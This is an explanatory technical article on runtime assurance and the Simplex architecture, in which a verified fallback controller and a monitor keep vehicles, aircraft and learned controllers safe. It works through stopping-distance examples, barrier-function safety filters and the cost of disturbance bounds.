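# Runtime assurance: falling back to a verified controller when assumptions break

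## What is a runtime assurance architecture?

Runtime assurance is a way of keeping a vehicle or machine safe while an unverified controller runs it. A monitor watches that controller, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when a safety rule is about to be broken. Engineers use it with human pilots, flight software too large to verify and, increasingly, neural networks.

In May 2016 such a system saved a student pilot over Arizona. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how the student passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the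 jets had carried for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

All four parts of a runtime assurance architecture were at work in those seconds. The *primary controller* normally controls the vehicle, and here it was the student pilot. The *monitor* reads sensors and commands to determine whether the primary controller may stay in control. In the F-16, it compared a predicted recovery path with the terrain below. The *fallback controller*, also called the backup, baseline or recovery controller, is a simple, verified controller that takes over when needed. Here it performed a fixed roll and pull-up. The *switching logic* follows the monitor's decision by connecting one of the two controllers to the actuators (the brakes, motors or control surfaces that move the vehicle). If a neural network replaced the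 student, the other three parts could stay the same, because the mechanism does not depend on how the primary controller works inside.

### Why a small fallback is easier to trust

In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if its probability is at most one in a billion per flight hour. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so nobody can demonstrate such a figure by test flights alone, and a software update would restart the count. Proof is also difficult because it has to cover every state the software can reach, and a complex program has too many. Researchers have proved some properties of some neural networks, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that learned controllers are often too complex and changeable for a rigorous guarantee.

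Some primary controllers cannot be verified at all. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), the computer scientist Lui Sha gives the example of a patient who presses a button for more morphine after surgery. No one can verify the patient's behavior, but the pump must be safe however the patient uses the button.

The fallback avoids these difficulties because its job is much smaller. It does not have to reach the destination, save fuel or give a comfortable ride. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a fundamental asymmetry, since the safe controller need not offer the functions of the advanced one. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, uses power steering to separate performance requirements from safety requirements. Power assistance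 makes steering easy, which is a performance requirement, while a mechanical linkage meets the safety requirement that the driver can still steer when the power fails. Engineers can verify the fallback once and do not have to repeat that work when someone rewrites the advanced controller.

Sha turned this into a general argument in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary under the same title, sets out its three premises: complexity breeds bugs, the last bugs take far more effort to remove than the first, and budgets are finite. A simple formula satisfies them. If *C* is a program's complexity, *E* the effort spent on it and *k* a constant, the probability that it runs without failure for a time *t* is

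R = e^(−kCt/E).

Suppose the whole budget buys a program with a reliability of 90 percent. A traditional way to improve on this is to have three teams write three versions and let the majority decide. Each team has a third of the effort, which triples the exponent, so each version's reliability is only 0.9³, or about 73 percent. The chance that at least two of the three work is 3(0.73)² − 2(0.73)³, or about 82 percent, which is worse than the single program. But if the same third of the budget is spent on a core one tenth as complex, the core's reliability is 0.9^0.3, or about 97 percent.

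The formula does not always favor Sha's approach. If the whole budget would produce one program that is 99 percent reliable, three voting versions reach 99.7 percent. But that result requires the versions to fail independently, and Foo points out that no known method ensures this. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) raises the same concern about learned components, in which correlated and design-level faults are common. The 97 percent figure also applies only to the core. The whole system benefits only if something catches the complex program's failures in time, and the assumption of a perfect check is hard to meet in practice.

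Sometimes the output is easy to check. Sha's example pairs a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify with a slow, verified one. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, then checks in one pass that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. In a vehicle, it is often impossible to tell whether a single steering command is correct, so Sha checks its consequence. The switching logic accepts the command only if the simple controller could still handle the resulting state. The Boeing 777 follows this pattern. Its sophisticated normal controller is supposed to stay within the range of flight that a secondary controller can stabilize, and the secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that have more than 25 years of service.

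The architecture is older than the 2001 argument. Its developers first built it to let engineers upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely without shutting them down. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wrote for industrial and defense users who had become afraid to change their own software. In one anecdote, the last attempt to change a plant's control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. Their design, Simplex, let a plant install a new controller while the process ran and kept a trusted one ready in case the new one misbehaved. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base, and invited the audience to insert bugs into the running software, but the bugs could not degrade the control. Seto, Krogh and colleagues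 (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the method to a semiconductor manufacturing process. By the time of *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers were using it to contain deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error.

### Three sets of states

Three sets of states determine when the fallback should take over. They are easiest to see in a car driving straight at a wall. If the car is traveling at 20 meters per second (72 kilometers per hour) and its brakes slow it by 5 meters per second every second, it needs four seconds and 40 meters to stop.

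The *constraint set* contains every state in which no safety rule is currently broken. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. If the rule is that the car must not touch the wall, the car is still in the constraint set, even though it is certain to crash.

The *safe set* is the smaller set of states from which the fallback can keep the system inside the constraint set from then on. At 20 meters per second, the car is in the safe set only if it has at least 40 meters of road left. At 10 meters per second, it needs only 10 meters. The safe set depends on the fallback as well as the car. A fallback that could swerve as well as brake might keep the car safe with 30 meters left at 20 meters per second, and one with weaker brakes would need more than 40.

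If the monitor waited until the car reached the edge of the safe set, there would be no time to react. It therefore uses a still smaller *trigger set*, the states in which the primary controller stays in control. In the example, this set ends at 50 meters. The extra 10 meters are the distance the car covers in the half second it takes for the monitor to detect the danger and the switching logic to act. A wider margin would allow for a slower reaction but would also rule out more driving that is in fact safe, a drawback engineers call *conservatism*.

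In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation written under Sha, Crenshaw (2008) trusts the complex controller on the condition that obeying its command now must not stop the simple controller from ensuring safety at the next step. A car 3 meters from a wall and moving toward it at 3 meters per second is safe at that moment but fails this condition.

### The guarantee and its five assumptions

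Once the sets are defined, engineers can prove that nothing the primary controller does will break the safety rule. The proof depends on assumptions about everything except the primary controller.

1. The vehicle model is accurate. A given brake command slows the car as the equations predict. If a heavy trailer cuts the braking from 5 to 4 meters per second each second, the car needs 50 meters to stop. Having used 10 of its 50 meters on the reaction, it hits the wall at about 9 meters per second.
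2. The sensors are accurate. The distance and speed that the monitor reads are the true ones, within a stated error.
3. Outside influences stay within the *disturbance bound*, the largest slope, gust or other push that the proof allows for.
4. The fallback has the authority that the proof gives it. Its code runs uncorrupted, its commands reach the brakes, and the brakes can deliver the force.
5. The reaction is fast enough. If the handover takes a full second instead of half a second, the car has 30 meters left when it starts to brake and hits the wall at 10 meters per second.

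In the second half of the list, the proof depends on the computer as much as on the car. Sha explicitly requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component or the architecture around it, and that the simple component runs on time.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, real systems rarely if ever obey their models precisely, and a significant deviation makes the guarantee invalid. Designers can widen the margins to allow for modest errors, but they cannot allow for errors they have not thought of. Crenshaw observes that a Simplex system is robust only against the faults its developers anticipated, and that the early pendulum, which tolerated every bug the audience supplied, could not have survived a faulty or corrupt sensor. This is also why Hobbs and colleagues do not regard runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller, even though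 their proofs hold for any primary controller. Safety depends on the five assumptions less often when that controller seldom drives toward the wall.

Engineers assemble the overall proof by *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each component has a contract that states what it guarantees about its output if its input meets certain assumptions. The distance sensor guarantees a true reading, assuming that it has a clear view of the wall. The monitor and switching logic assume a true reading and guarantee that the fallback has control before the car is within 40 meters of the wall. The fallback assumes 40 meters of road and brakes that work as modeled, and it guarantees a stop. Because one component's guarantee supplies the next one's assumption, different teams can verify the parts separately and combine the results into a proof about the whole car. The method also identifies the assumptions about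 the world that no component guarantees, such as the clear view, the grip of the road and the strength of the wind. Engineers have to justify these by measurement or check them while the car is moving.

### Safety, the mission and the enemy

The guarantee covers only the safety rule, so a car that stops before every wall satisfies it but may never reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most work has concentrated on collisions, road boundaries and single maneuvers. Safety in these respects does not ensure that the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget. Some designs also try to preserve the mission. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which handle the emergency and return control as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which continue the rest of the task at lower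 performance. Reversionary controllers have more to verify because they perform more functions.

Whether faults are accidental or deliberate also matters. Aviation's one-in-a-billion standard is a rate, and the rates of independent faults can be multiplied. If each of two sensors gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, both will fail by chance in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. That calculation doesn't apply to an enemy who can deceive both sensors and choose to do it when it matters. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish security from safety partly by intent, and define security as freedom from harm by others.

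The guarantee does cover one kind of attack. The proof holds for every behavior of the primary controller, so it still holds if an attacker takes over that controller, as long as the intrusion stays there. Sha and colleagues had a version of this result in 1995. Their system, in which three computers monitored one another, tolerated malicious attempts by someone with full administrator rights on one machine. The theorem required that the attack stay confined to that machine.

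So an attacker who makes the primary controller drive badly can spoil the mission but cannot cause the crash unless one of the five assumptions is also broken. For example, if a false signal makes the wall appear 60 meters away when it is 30, the monitor calculates that the car is well inside the trigger set and leaves the primary controller in charge, even though too little road is left to stop. The safety layer also gives an attacker more software to attack, which Hobbs and colleagues count among the reasons not to use runtime assurance where a simple controller would suffice.

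## How does a Simplex system decide when to hand over control?

A Simplex system applies Sha's test in every control cycle. The monitor predicts the state that the primary controller's next command would lead to. If the fallback could not keep the vehicle safe from that state, it takes over.

Suppose a small vehicle is 8 meters from an obstacle and moving toward it at 3.5 meters per second. It can brake or accelerate by at most 1 meter per second every second, and the monitor checks it every half second. Stopping from a speed *v* with a deceleration *a* takes a distance of v²/2a, here 6.125 meters, so the vehicle is in the safe set with almost two meters to spare. If the primary controller then commands full acceleration, half a second later the vehicle is 6.125 meters from the obstacle, moving at 4 meters per second, and needs 8 meters to stop. If the fallback took over only then, the vehicle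 would hit the obstacle at about 1.9 meters per second. The monitor therefore has to predict where the vehicle is heading and switch to the fallback while the vehicle is still safe.

| Command for the next half second | Speed afterward | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full acceleration | 4.0 m/s | 6.125 m | 8.0 m | Fallback takes over |
| Constant speed | 3.5 m/s | 6.25 m | 6.125 m | Command passes |
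| Full braking | 3.0 m/s | 6.375 m | 4.5 m | Command passes |

Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, reduce this test to one line, and the proof that it works is also short. Suppose the vehicle is in the safe set now. If the command passes the check, the next state is also in the safe set. If the command fails, the fallback takes over, which by definition keeps the vehicle in the safe set. So a vehicle that starts in the safe set stays there, whatever the primary controller does.

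A cruder rule ignores the command. It shrinks the safe set by the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time step, and switches whenever the vehicle is outside the smaller set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this as a common technique. It needs no prediction, but at 8 meters it would switch even if the primary controller were already braking.

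### Formula or simulation

The monitor must be able to check whether a predicted state is in the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit descriptions of that set.

An *explicit* description is a function *h* of the state *x*, with h(x) ≥ 0 for states in the safe set and h(x) < 0 for all others. For the vehicle, h = 2d − v², where *d* is the distance to the obstacle. Half of *h* is the distance that would remain after a full stop. The value of *h* is 3.75 at the start and −3.75 after half a second of full acceleration. During full braking, *h* stays constant because the distance to the obstacle shrinks as fast as the stopping distance, so the fallback can never turn a positive *h* negative.

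Few systems have such a convenient formula. Engineers often look for a *Lyapunov function* *V* instead, a quantity comparable to energy that keeps falling while the fallback is in control. If *V* is below 1 when the fallback takes over, it will stay below 1, so h = 1 − V describes a safe set, provided that no state with V ≤ 1 breaks a safety rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a mass on a damped spring whose position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. They use V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂². The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse that covers about 69 percent of the permitted square. The monitor would reject every state outside the ellipse, including some that are safe.

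If the equations of motion and the safety rules are both linear, software can find a fallback and its switching rule together by solving linear matrix inequalities, a well-understood kind of optimization problem. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), engineers have used this method for systems as complicated as the automated landing of an F-16. Nonlinear systems have no such direct method. One alternative is *reachability analysis*, which computes every state a system can get to. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) start with a few initial states and add every state the fallback can reach from them until nothing new appears. If the finished set contains no forbidden state, it is a safe set. But no algorithm can compute reachable states exactly for every system, so the tools overestimate them, and the errors accumulate.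 A safe fallback can then fail the test in many states, which makes the safe set too small and causes unnecessary switches.

An *implicit* description uses simulation instead of a formula. The monitor simulates the fallback from the predicted state to check whether it reaches an end state already known to be safe. This can be a standstill for a car, a circle clear of obstacles for a fixed-wing aircraft, or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. In the simulation, the vehicle that has accelerated to 4 meters per second has 2.625 meters left after one second of braking and 0.125 meters after two, then collides in the third, so the monitor rejects the command. Auto GCAS predicts its recovery path with this kind of simulation.

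A formula takes a long time to derive but almost none to evaluate, while a simulation needs little preparation but has to run in every cycle. A simulation is easier to adapt to a changing environment because engineers only need to update its inputs. However, its forecasts get less accurate further into the future, and checking separate points in time does not strictly prove what happens between them. Many designs combine the two methods. Engineers work out a modest set of safe end states in advance, and a short simulation checks whether the system can reach one of them. The simulation can be shorter if the set is larger.

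### What delay costs

The margin around the trigger set has to allow for the worst the primary controller can do between two checks, which is to accelerate. If it might accelerate for half a second before the fallback takes over, a vehicle moving at 3.5 meters per second has to be at least 9.875 meters away when that half second begins, 3.75 meters more than its stopping distance. That margin is more than twice the 1.75 meters the vehicle would cover at constant speed, because acceleration makes it travel farther before braking and also lengthens the stop. The margin falls to about 0.7 meters with a delay of a tenth of a second and grows to 8 meters with a delay of a full second.

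The margin also depends on how often the monitor checks the state. In *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for safe robots, the monitor reads the state at least once in every interval Δ and switches if the robot could leave the safe region within 2Δ. It looks two intervals ahead because a robot may enter the danger zone just after one check and must still be inside the safe region at the next. Under this rule, a vehicle checked every half second needs the 8-meter margin.

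A long interval between checks can even cause the monitor to miss the condition that should trigger the fallback. If that condition held only on a one-meter stretch of road, a vehicle that moves 1.75 meters between checks could cross the stretch without being checked. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) therefore extends its proofs to runs of unlimited length only if the time step is short enough not to skip the trigger. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the guarantee also requires the monitor and the fallback to run in every control cycle, which is one reason System-Level Simplex puts them on separate hardware.

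### Handing control back

In an *unlatched* system, the primary controller gets control back as soon as the danger condition ends. A *latched* system keeps the fallback in charge until a separate release condition is met. That condition might be the end of a fixed period, a particular state or a decision by a human operator. Auto GCAS latches temporarily, holding its maneuver until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

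The difference shows when the primary controller keeps commanding full acceleration toward the obstacle. A latched fallback brakes for 3.5 seconds and stops the vehicle 1.875 meters short. An unlatched one brakes for two seconds, until the vehicle is 3 meters away at 1.5 meters per second. Half a second of acceleration then passes the check, so the vehicle speeds up before the fallback brakes again and stops it 12.5 centimeters from the obstacle. Both are safe, but switching back and forth between controllers, which engineers call *chatter*, wears out actuators, interrupts other equipment and is unpleasant for passengers. Avoiding chatter is one reason to use filters that adjust commands gradually instead of switching.

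A Simplex system can avoid most of the frequent switching between controllers by using *hysteresis*, which makes the condition for returning control to the primary controller stricter than the condition for taking it away. In *SOTER*, the primary controller regains control only in a smaller, "safer" region. Enlarging this region lets the primary controller run more of the time, but it also brings the boundaries for returning and taking away control closer together, which makes frequent switching more likely.

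*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives two rules for returning control to the primary controller, which the original Simplex did not do automatically. Under the first, the system simulates the primary controller for some time ahead and returns control only if no new switch would occur. Under the second, the system waits until the vehicle is far enough from the switching boundary. The paper's simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and can brake at 1.6 m/s². At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would leave less than 0.41 meters to an obstacle, and it gives control back only at 0.81 meters. A badly chosen return rule reduces performance but cannot cause a collision, because the monitor still checks every command after the return.

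### Retraining the primary controller

Neural Simplex also retrains the primary controller, a neural network, while the fallback is in control. In this *shadow mode*, the network keeps proposing commands, but the system simulates their effects instead of carrying them out. The training algorithm rewards useful commands and heavily penalizes any from which the fallback could not have recovered.

In 10,000 simulated runs through a field of obstacles, the fallback took over 456 times, which produced about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. The number of runs in which it issued an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached its target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, presumably because they did not focus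 on the situations where the network had failed.

A second test used an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the most the fallback can do about an overdose is turn the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and it issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. After 61 updates, it issued no unrecoverable commands in testing.

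A safety layer that corrects a learning controller without penalizing its mistakes can leave it dependent on correction. In one comparison on an inverted pendulum, some networks had every unrecoverable command replaced with a safe one during training and learned only from the replacement. Once trained, they issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests. Networks penalized for such commands during training issued none.

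Shadow mode needs a simulation of the vehicle. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes a later design with the same kind of retraining, but preferably using commands the fallback actually carries out, which doesn't require a simulation. *Synergistic Simplex* applies the cooperation between the safe and learned parts to perception instead of control.

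Retraining reduces how often the system needs the fallback, but 8 failures remained, so the fallback is still necessary. The guarantee depends on a verified fallback, a correct switching rule and an accurate model. Phan and colleagues also assume that both controllers have access to the full state of the system. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) examines whether the system can still evaluate the switching condition after an attacker corrupts the measurements.

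### Using a fallback nobody has verified

Verifying the fallback can be the hardest part of the design. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues remove the need to verify it by checking its plans at run time (*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, 2021).

In each cycle, the fallback produces a sequence of commands that begins with the primary controller's proposed command. A decision module, which combines the monitor and the switching logic, simulates the sequence. If the vehicle would stay safe throughout and forever afterward, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command. Otherwise, it discards the new sequence and continues with the stored one.

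For the vehicle at 8 meters, suppose the primary controller proposes to hold its speed. The fallback completes the plan by adding braking to a standstill after half a second. The simulation shows the vehicle stopping 12.5 centimeters from the obstacle, so the module accepts the plan. Half a second later, the primary controller again proposes to hold its speed. No safe plan can begin that way, so the module starts the braking from the plan it accepted earlier. This would work even if the fallback's software crashed at that moment, because the module has already stored that plan.

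The safety proof requires only that the system start with a safe plan and that the module never replace it with an unsafe one. A module that rejected every proposal would meet this requirement but be useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove *transparency*, which means that the primary controller keeps control throughout if every command it issues is recoverable, the fallback always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

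Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s that fly toward one another from points on a circle. The fallback used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which they had adapted from pairs of aircraft to groups. The aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four, the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex interfered less with their routes, letting them pass at 1,600 feet. With fifteen, it kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

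Such thin margins are acceptable only if the model is right, and the guarantee now depends on the decision module and the model alone. Speed may also limit the method. For seven simulated robots with uncertain positions or movements, a laptop computed the reachable states in about 2 milliseconds. The F-16 model ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one such laptop simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, it would run less than four times faster than real time, so it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions. If an answer is late, the system stays safe by continuing the stored plan, but the primary controller is no longer in control.

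### Splitting the decision between components

Large systems have several controllers, and a safety rule may depend on more than one of them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a rover that must never run out of power. A mission planner chooses the rover's targets, and a navigation component drives it to them. Each component has its own primary controller, fallback and switch.

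If a rover's battery runs low, the planner's fallback sends the rover back to the last power station it passed. This is safe only if the trip stays within a known energy budget. Navigation's primary controller does not guarantee that, but its fallback does, by retracing the recorded path. So navigation must fall back whenever the planner does. Engineers can write these dependencies as assume-guarantee contracts and derive when each component must switch without modeling the whole rover.

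The planner turns back when the battery level *B* satisfies

B ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + (1 + ε)F.

Here E₁ is the most energy the rover can use before the next decision, E₂ is the energy needed to turn around, E₃ is the energy needed to return over the distance covered before that decision, and *F* is the energy spent since the last station. The factor ε allows for errors in retracing the path. In a simulated run with a battery of 100 units, the rover turned back at 29.07 units and reached the station with 0.07 left.

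This switch is barely conservative, but the design relies on strong assumptions. Phan and colleagues set ε to zero because the simulation had no errors. If the return trip had needed about a quarter of a percent more energy, the rover would have been stranded. The proof that the rover never hits an obstacle also assumes that it can stop instantly and that obstacles do not move.

### Computing the safe set while driving

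A safe set computed in advance has to cover every situation the designers expect, though most are irrelevant at any given moment. *Real-time reachability* computes only what can happen from the current state. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies it to vehicles with learned controllers. The monitor computes all the states the vehicle could reach over a short period, and the fallback takes over if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a state an opposing vehicle could reach.

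Working with sets also accounts for measurement error. In the braking example, holding a constant speed passed the check by 12.5 centimeters. But if the speed sensor may be wrong by 0.1 meters per second, the true speed could be 3.6 meters per second, and the vehicle would then have 6.2 meters left and need 6.48 to stop. A single unsafe state like this in the set is enough for the system to reject the command.

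The drawback of reachability methods is computing time. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) describes them as too slow at run time for systems with many variables, and uses reinforcement learning to train the decision logic instead. This makes the decision fast, but it puts a learned component in a part of the architecture that needs to be verified.

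Maderbacher and colleagues still rely on proofs, but their software does them gradually, while the system runs. It starts with a small set of safe states. When a command from the primary controller would leave this set, the software tries to prove that the fallback could cope with the new state. If the proof succeeds, the state permanently joins the safe set. In their simplest example, a variable must stay between −3 and 8, and the initial safe set runs from −1 to 2. One such proof extends the set to 4. At 6 the fallback would fail, so the software searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the safe set and adds that sequence to the fallback. A further repair extends the safe set to 8. A vehicle that lacks the computing power to finish a proof in time can let the fallback take over and complete the proof later.

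In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) did nearly all the computing at the design stage. Their delivery robot had to stay within one meter of its path. It had two fallbacks, a slower one that could recover from more states and a faster one that returned to the path sooner. For each fallback, they computed separate safe sets for different path curvatures, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and combines only the safe sets that apply to it. The primary controller keeps control as long as either fallback could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the slower fallback can hand over to the faster one, and the primary controller regains control once the robot is well inside a small core region.

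On the real robot, deciding whether to hand over control took 0.028 milliseconds on average over 81,749 cycles and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which was fast enough for the 50-millisecond control period. But the worst case was almost 150 times the average, and the decision could take longer than the measured maximum, so Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis.

The prediction was the weak point. In simulations that used the same equations as the safe sets, looking one control period ahead was enough to keep the robot within its one-meter limit. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 meters in 4,000 runs with injected faults. On the real robot, the same rule failed in every configuration, with deviations of 5.4 to 11.4 meters. Looking ten periods ahead worked for each fallback alone, but the robot still broke the limit three times when both were in use. Only looking fifteen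 periods (0.75 seconds) ahead kept the robot within the limit in every configuration.

The system also kept a neural network within 0.41 meters of the path on an urban test track, using a horizon of twelve periods and intervening briefly about once per run. These horizons came from trial runs rather than a proof. Jäger and colleagues propose including wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits in the offline verification so that engineers could derive the horizon instead of tuning it.

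## Can a safety filter hold against bounded disturbances?

A Simplex system can only accept a command or hand control to the fallback. A *safety filter* can also change the command, but only as much as safety requires. If the primary controller commands full acceleration when the vehicle can safely do no more than hold its speed, the filter changes the command to hold speed. Engineers can also design the filter to guarantee safety under any disturbance up to a stated size, such as wind or an opponent's push, provided the vehicle's actuators are strong enough to counter it.

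### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

Most of these filters use a *control barrier function*, a function *h* that describes the safe set by h ≥ 0, such as h = 2d − v² for the braking vehicle. The vehicle stays in the safe set if *h* never falls any further once it reaches zero. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a rule applying only at exactly zero is impractical, because the boundary of the set has no volume. The filter therefore limits the fall everywhere:

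ḣ ≥ −α(h).

Here ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition allows *h* to fall quickly deep inside the safe set, only slowly near the boundary, and not at all at the boundary. *h* is a control barrier function only if every state in the safe set has at least one command that satisfies this condition.

In each control cycle, the filter takes the command u_des that the primary controller wants and solves a small optimization problem:

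minimize (u − u_des)² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where *u* can be any command the actuators are able to carry out. If u_des already satisfies the condition, it passes unchanged. With several actuators this becomes a *quadratic program*, a kind of problem for which software can find a solution whenever one exists.

For the vehicle, *u* is the commanded acceleration and ḣ = −2v(1 + u). Suppose α(h) = kh with k = 1 per second. At 8 meters and 3.5 meters per second, *h* is 3.75 and may fall by at most 3.75 per second, so *u* can be at most −0.46. If the primary controller commands full acceleration, the filter brakes gently instead. If that command continues, the braking rises smoothly to about 0.92 m/s² over the next three seconds, and the vehicle creeps to a halt just short of the obstacle. This gradual braking avoids most of the chatter of a Simplex system.

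However, the filter intervenes earlier than a switch would. In a simulation of the same kind of vehicle, Hobbs and colleagues found filters slightly more conservative than Simplex because of the α term. A steeper α reduces this conservatism but makes the intervention more abrupt. With k = 2, the vehicle at 8 meters could roughly hold its speed, and with k = 4 it could accelerate fully for a moment. If the filter updated only every half second, accelerating until the next update would carry the vehicle out of the safe set. Digital filters therefore often apply the limit to the predicted next state, requiring h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now) for some γ between 0 and 1.

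### What a disturbance bound costs

Suppose an opponent can push the vehicle toward the obstacle, adding up to 0.2 m/s² to its acceleration. Full braking may then slow it at as little as 0.8 m/s². Guaranteeing a stop within 8 meters requires a speed v that satisfies v²/1.6 ≤ 8, so the highest safe speed falls from 4 to about 3.58 meters per second.

A *robust* control barrier function builds this into the filter. The condition has to hold for every disturbance *w* within the bound, which means subtracting the effect of the worst one:

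ḣ(x, u) − (largest loss that any permitted *w* can cause) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The filter can't check every possible disturbance one by one, but Hobbs and colleagues note that if the set of disturbances has flat sides, the filter needs to check only its corners. Here the corners are pushes of 0.2 toward and away from the obstacle. Only the push toward the obstacle matters, because it makes *h* fall faster by 0.4v.

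Besides subtracting this loss, the designer has to shrink the safe set to the states where 1.6d − v² ≥ 0. With the old function h = 2d − v², a vehicle at 8 meters and 4 meters per second would have to brake at 1.2 m/s², more than its brakes can deliver.

| Largest push allowed for | Braking left over | Highest safe speed at 8 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 m/s² | 4.00 m/s |
| 0.2 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² | 3.58 m/s |
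| 0.4 m/s² | 0.6 m/s² | 3.10 m/s |
| 0.8 m/s² | 0.2 m/s² | 1.79 m/s |
| 1.0 m/s² | None | None |

Designing the filter for disturbances of up to 0.2 m/s² lowers the vehicle's allowed speed by about a tenth, and a bound of 0.8 m/s² lowers it by more than half. These reductions apply all the time, even if nothing ever pushes the vehicle. No filter can help against a push of 1 m/s², because it cancels the braking entirely.

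If the bound is too small, the vehicle can crash even when the filter works correctly. Suppose the vehicle is 8 meters from an obstacle and moving at 3.58 meters per second, the highest safe speed for a bound of 0.2 m/s². If the real push is 0.4 m/s², full braking slows the vehicle by only 0.6 m/s², so it would need 10.67 meters to stop and hits the obstacle at about 1.8 meters per second. A larger bound makes such a failure less likely, but it doesn't reduce the impact speed for a given excess over the bound. A vehicle at its highest safe speed 8 meters away hits the obstacle at about 1.8 meters per second if the push exceeds any bound by 0.2 m/s², and at 0.4 meters per second if the excess is only 0.01 m/s².

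Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, worked out how to calculate how far a system can stray. Engineers had usually left some extra room for errors but had no way to estimate how much they needed. A set is *input-to-state safe* if, under disturbances of size up to δ, the system stays within a slightly larger set,

h(x) + γ(δ) ≥ 0,

where γ increases with δ and γ(0) = 0. Without a disturbance, the larger set is the original one.

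Their example shows that an ordinary safe controller may not have this property. A quantity *x* changes at the rate −x + x²u and must not exceed 2. Setting u = 0 is safe because *x* then shrinks by itself. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the command when *x* is 2, *x* grows without limit. The controller u = −x² pushes *x* down harder as *x* grows. For disturbances of size at most δ, it guarantees that *x* stays below 2 + δ²/4, which is 2.25 for the same disturbance.

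The braking vehicle would need 2.67 meters of extra room. If the filter treated the obstacle as that much closer than it was, a vehicle subjected to the 0.4 push would stop just in time. Kolathaya and Ames acknowledge that the idea is less useful for large disturbances, because the larger set then extends far into the unsafe region.

### When the optimization has no solution

The guarantee also fails if no available command satisfies the condition. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) warns that conditions a drone could meet with unlimited thrust may be impossible to meet under its real limits.

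This happens easily when the safety rule concerns only position. The brakes change the vehicle's speed, which in turn changes its distance *d*, so the braking command does not appear in the rate of change of *d*. Ravaioli and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a *high-order* control barrier function, which applies the condition repeatedly until the command appears. For the vehicle, the first step might require that its speed never exceed half its distance (4 meters per second at 8 meters), and the second restricts how quickly it may approach that limit. But if the vehicle is at the limit at 8 meters, it would have to brake at 2 m/s² to stay within it, twice its maximum braking. The optimization then has no solution, although full braking would still just stop the vehicle in time.

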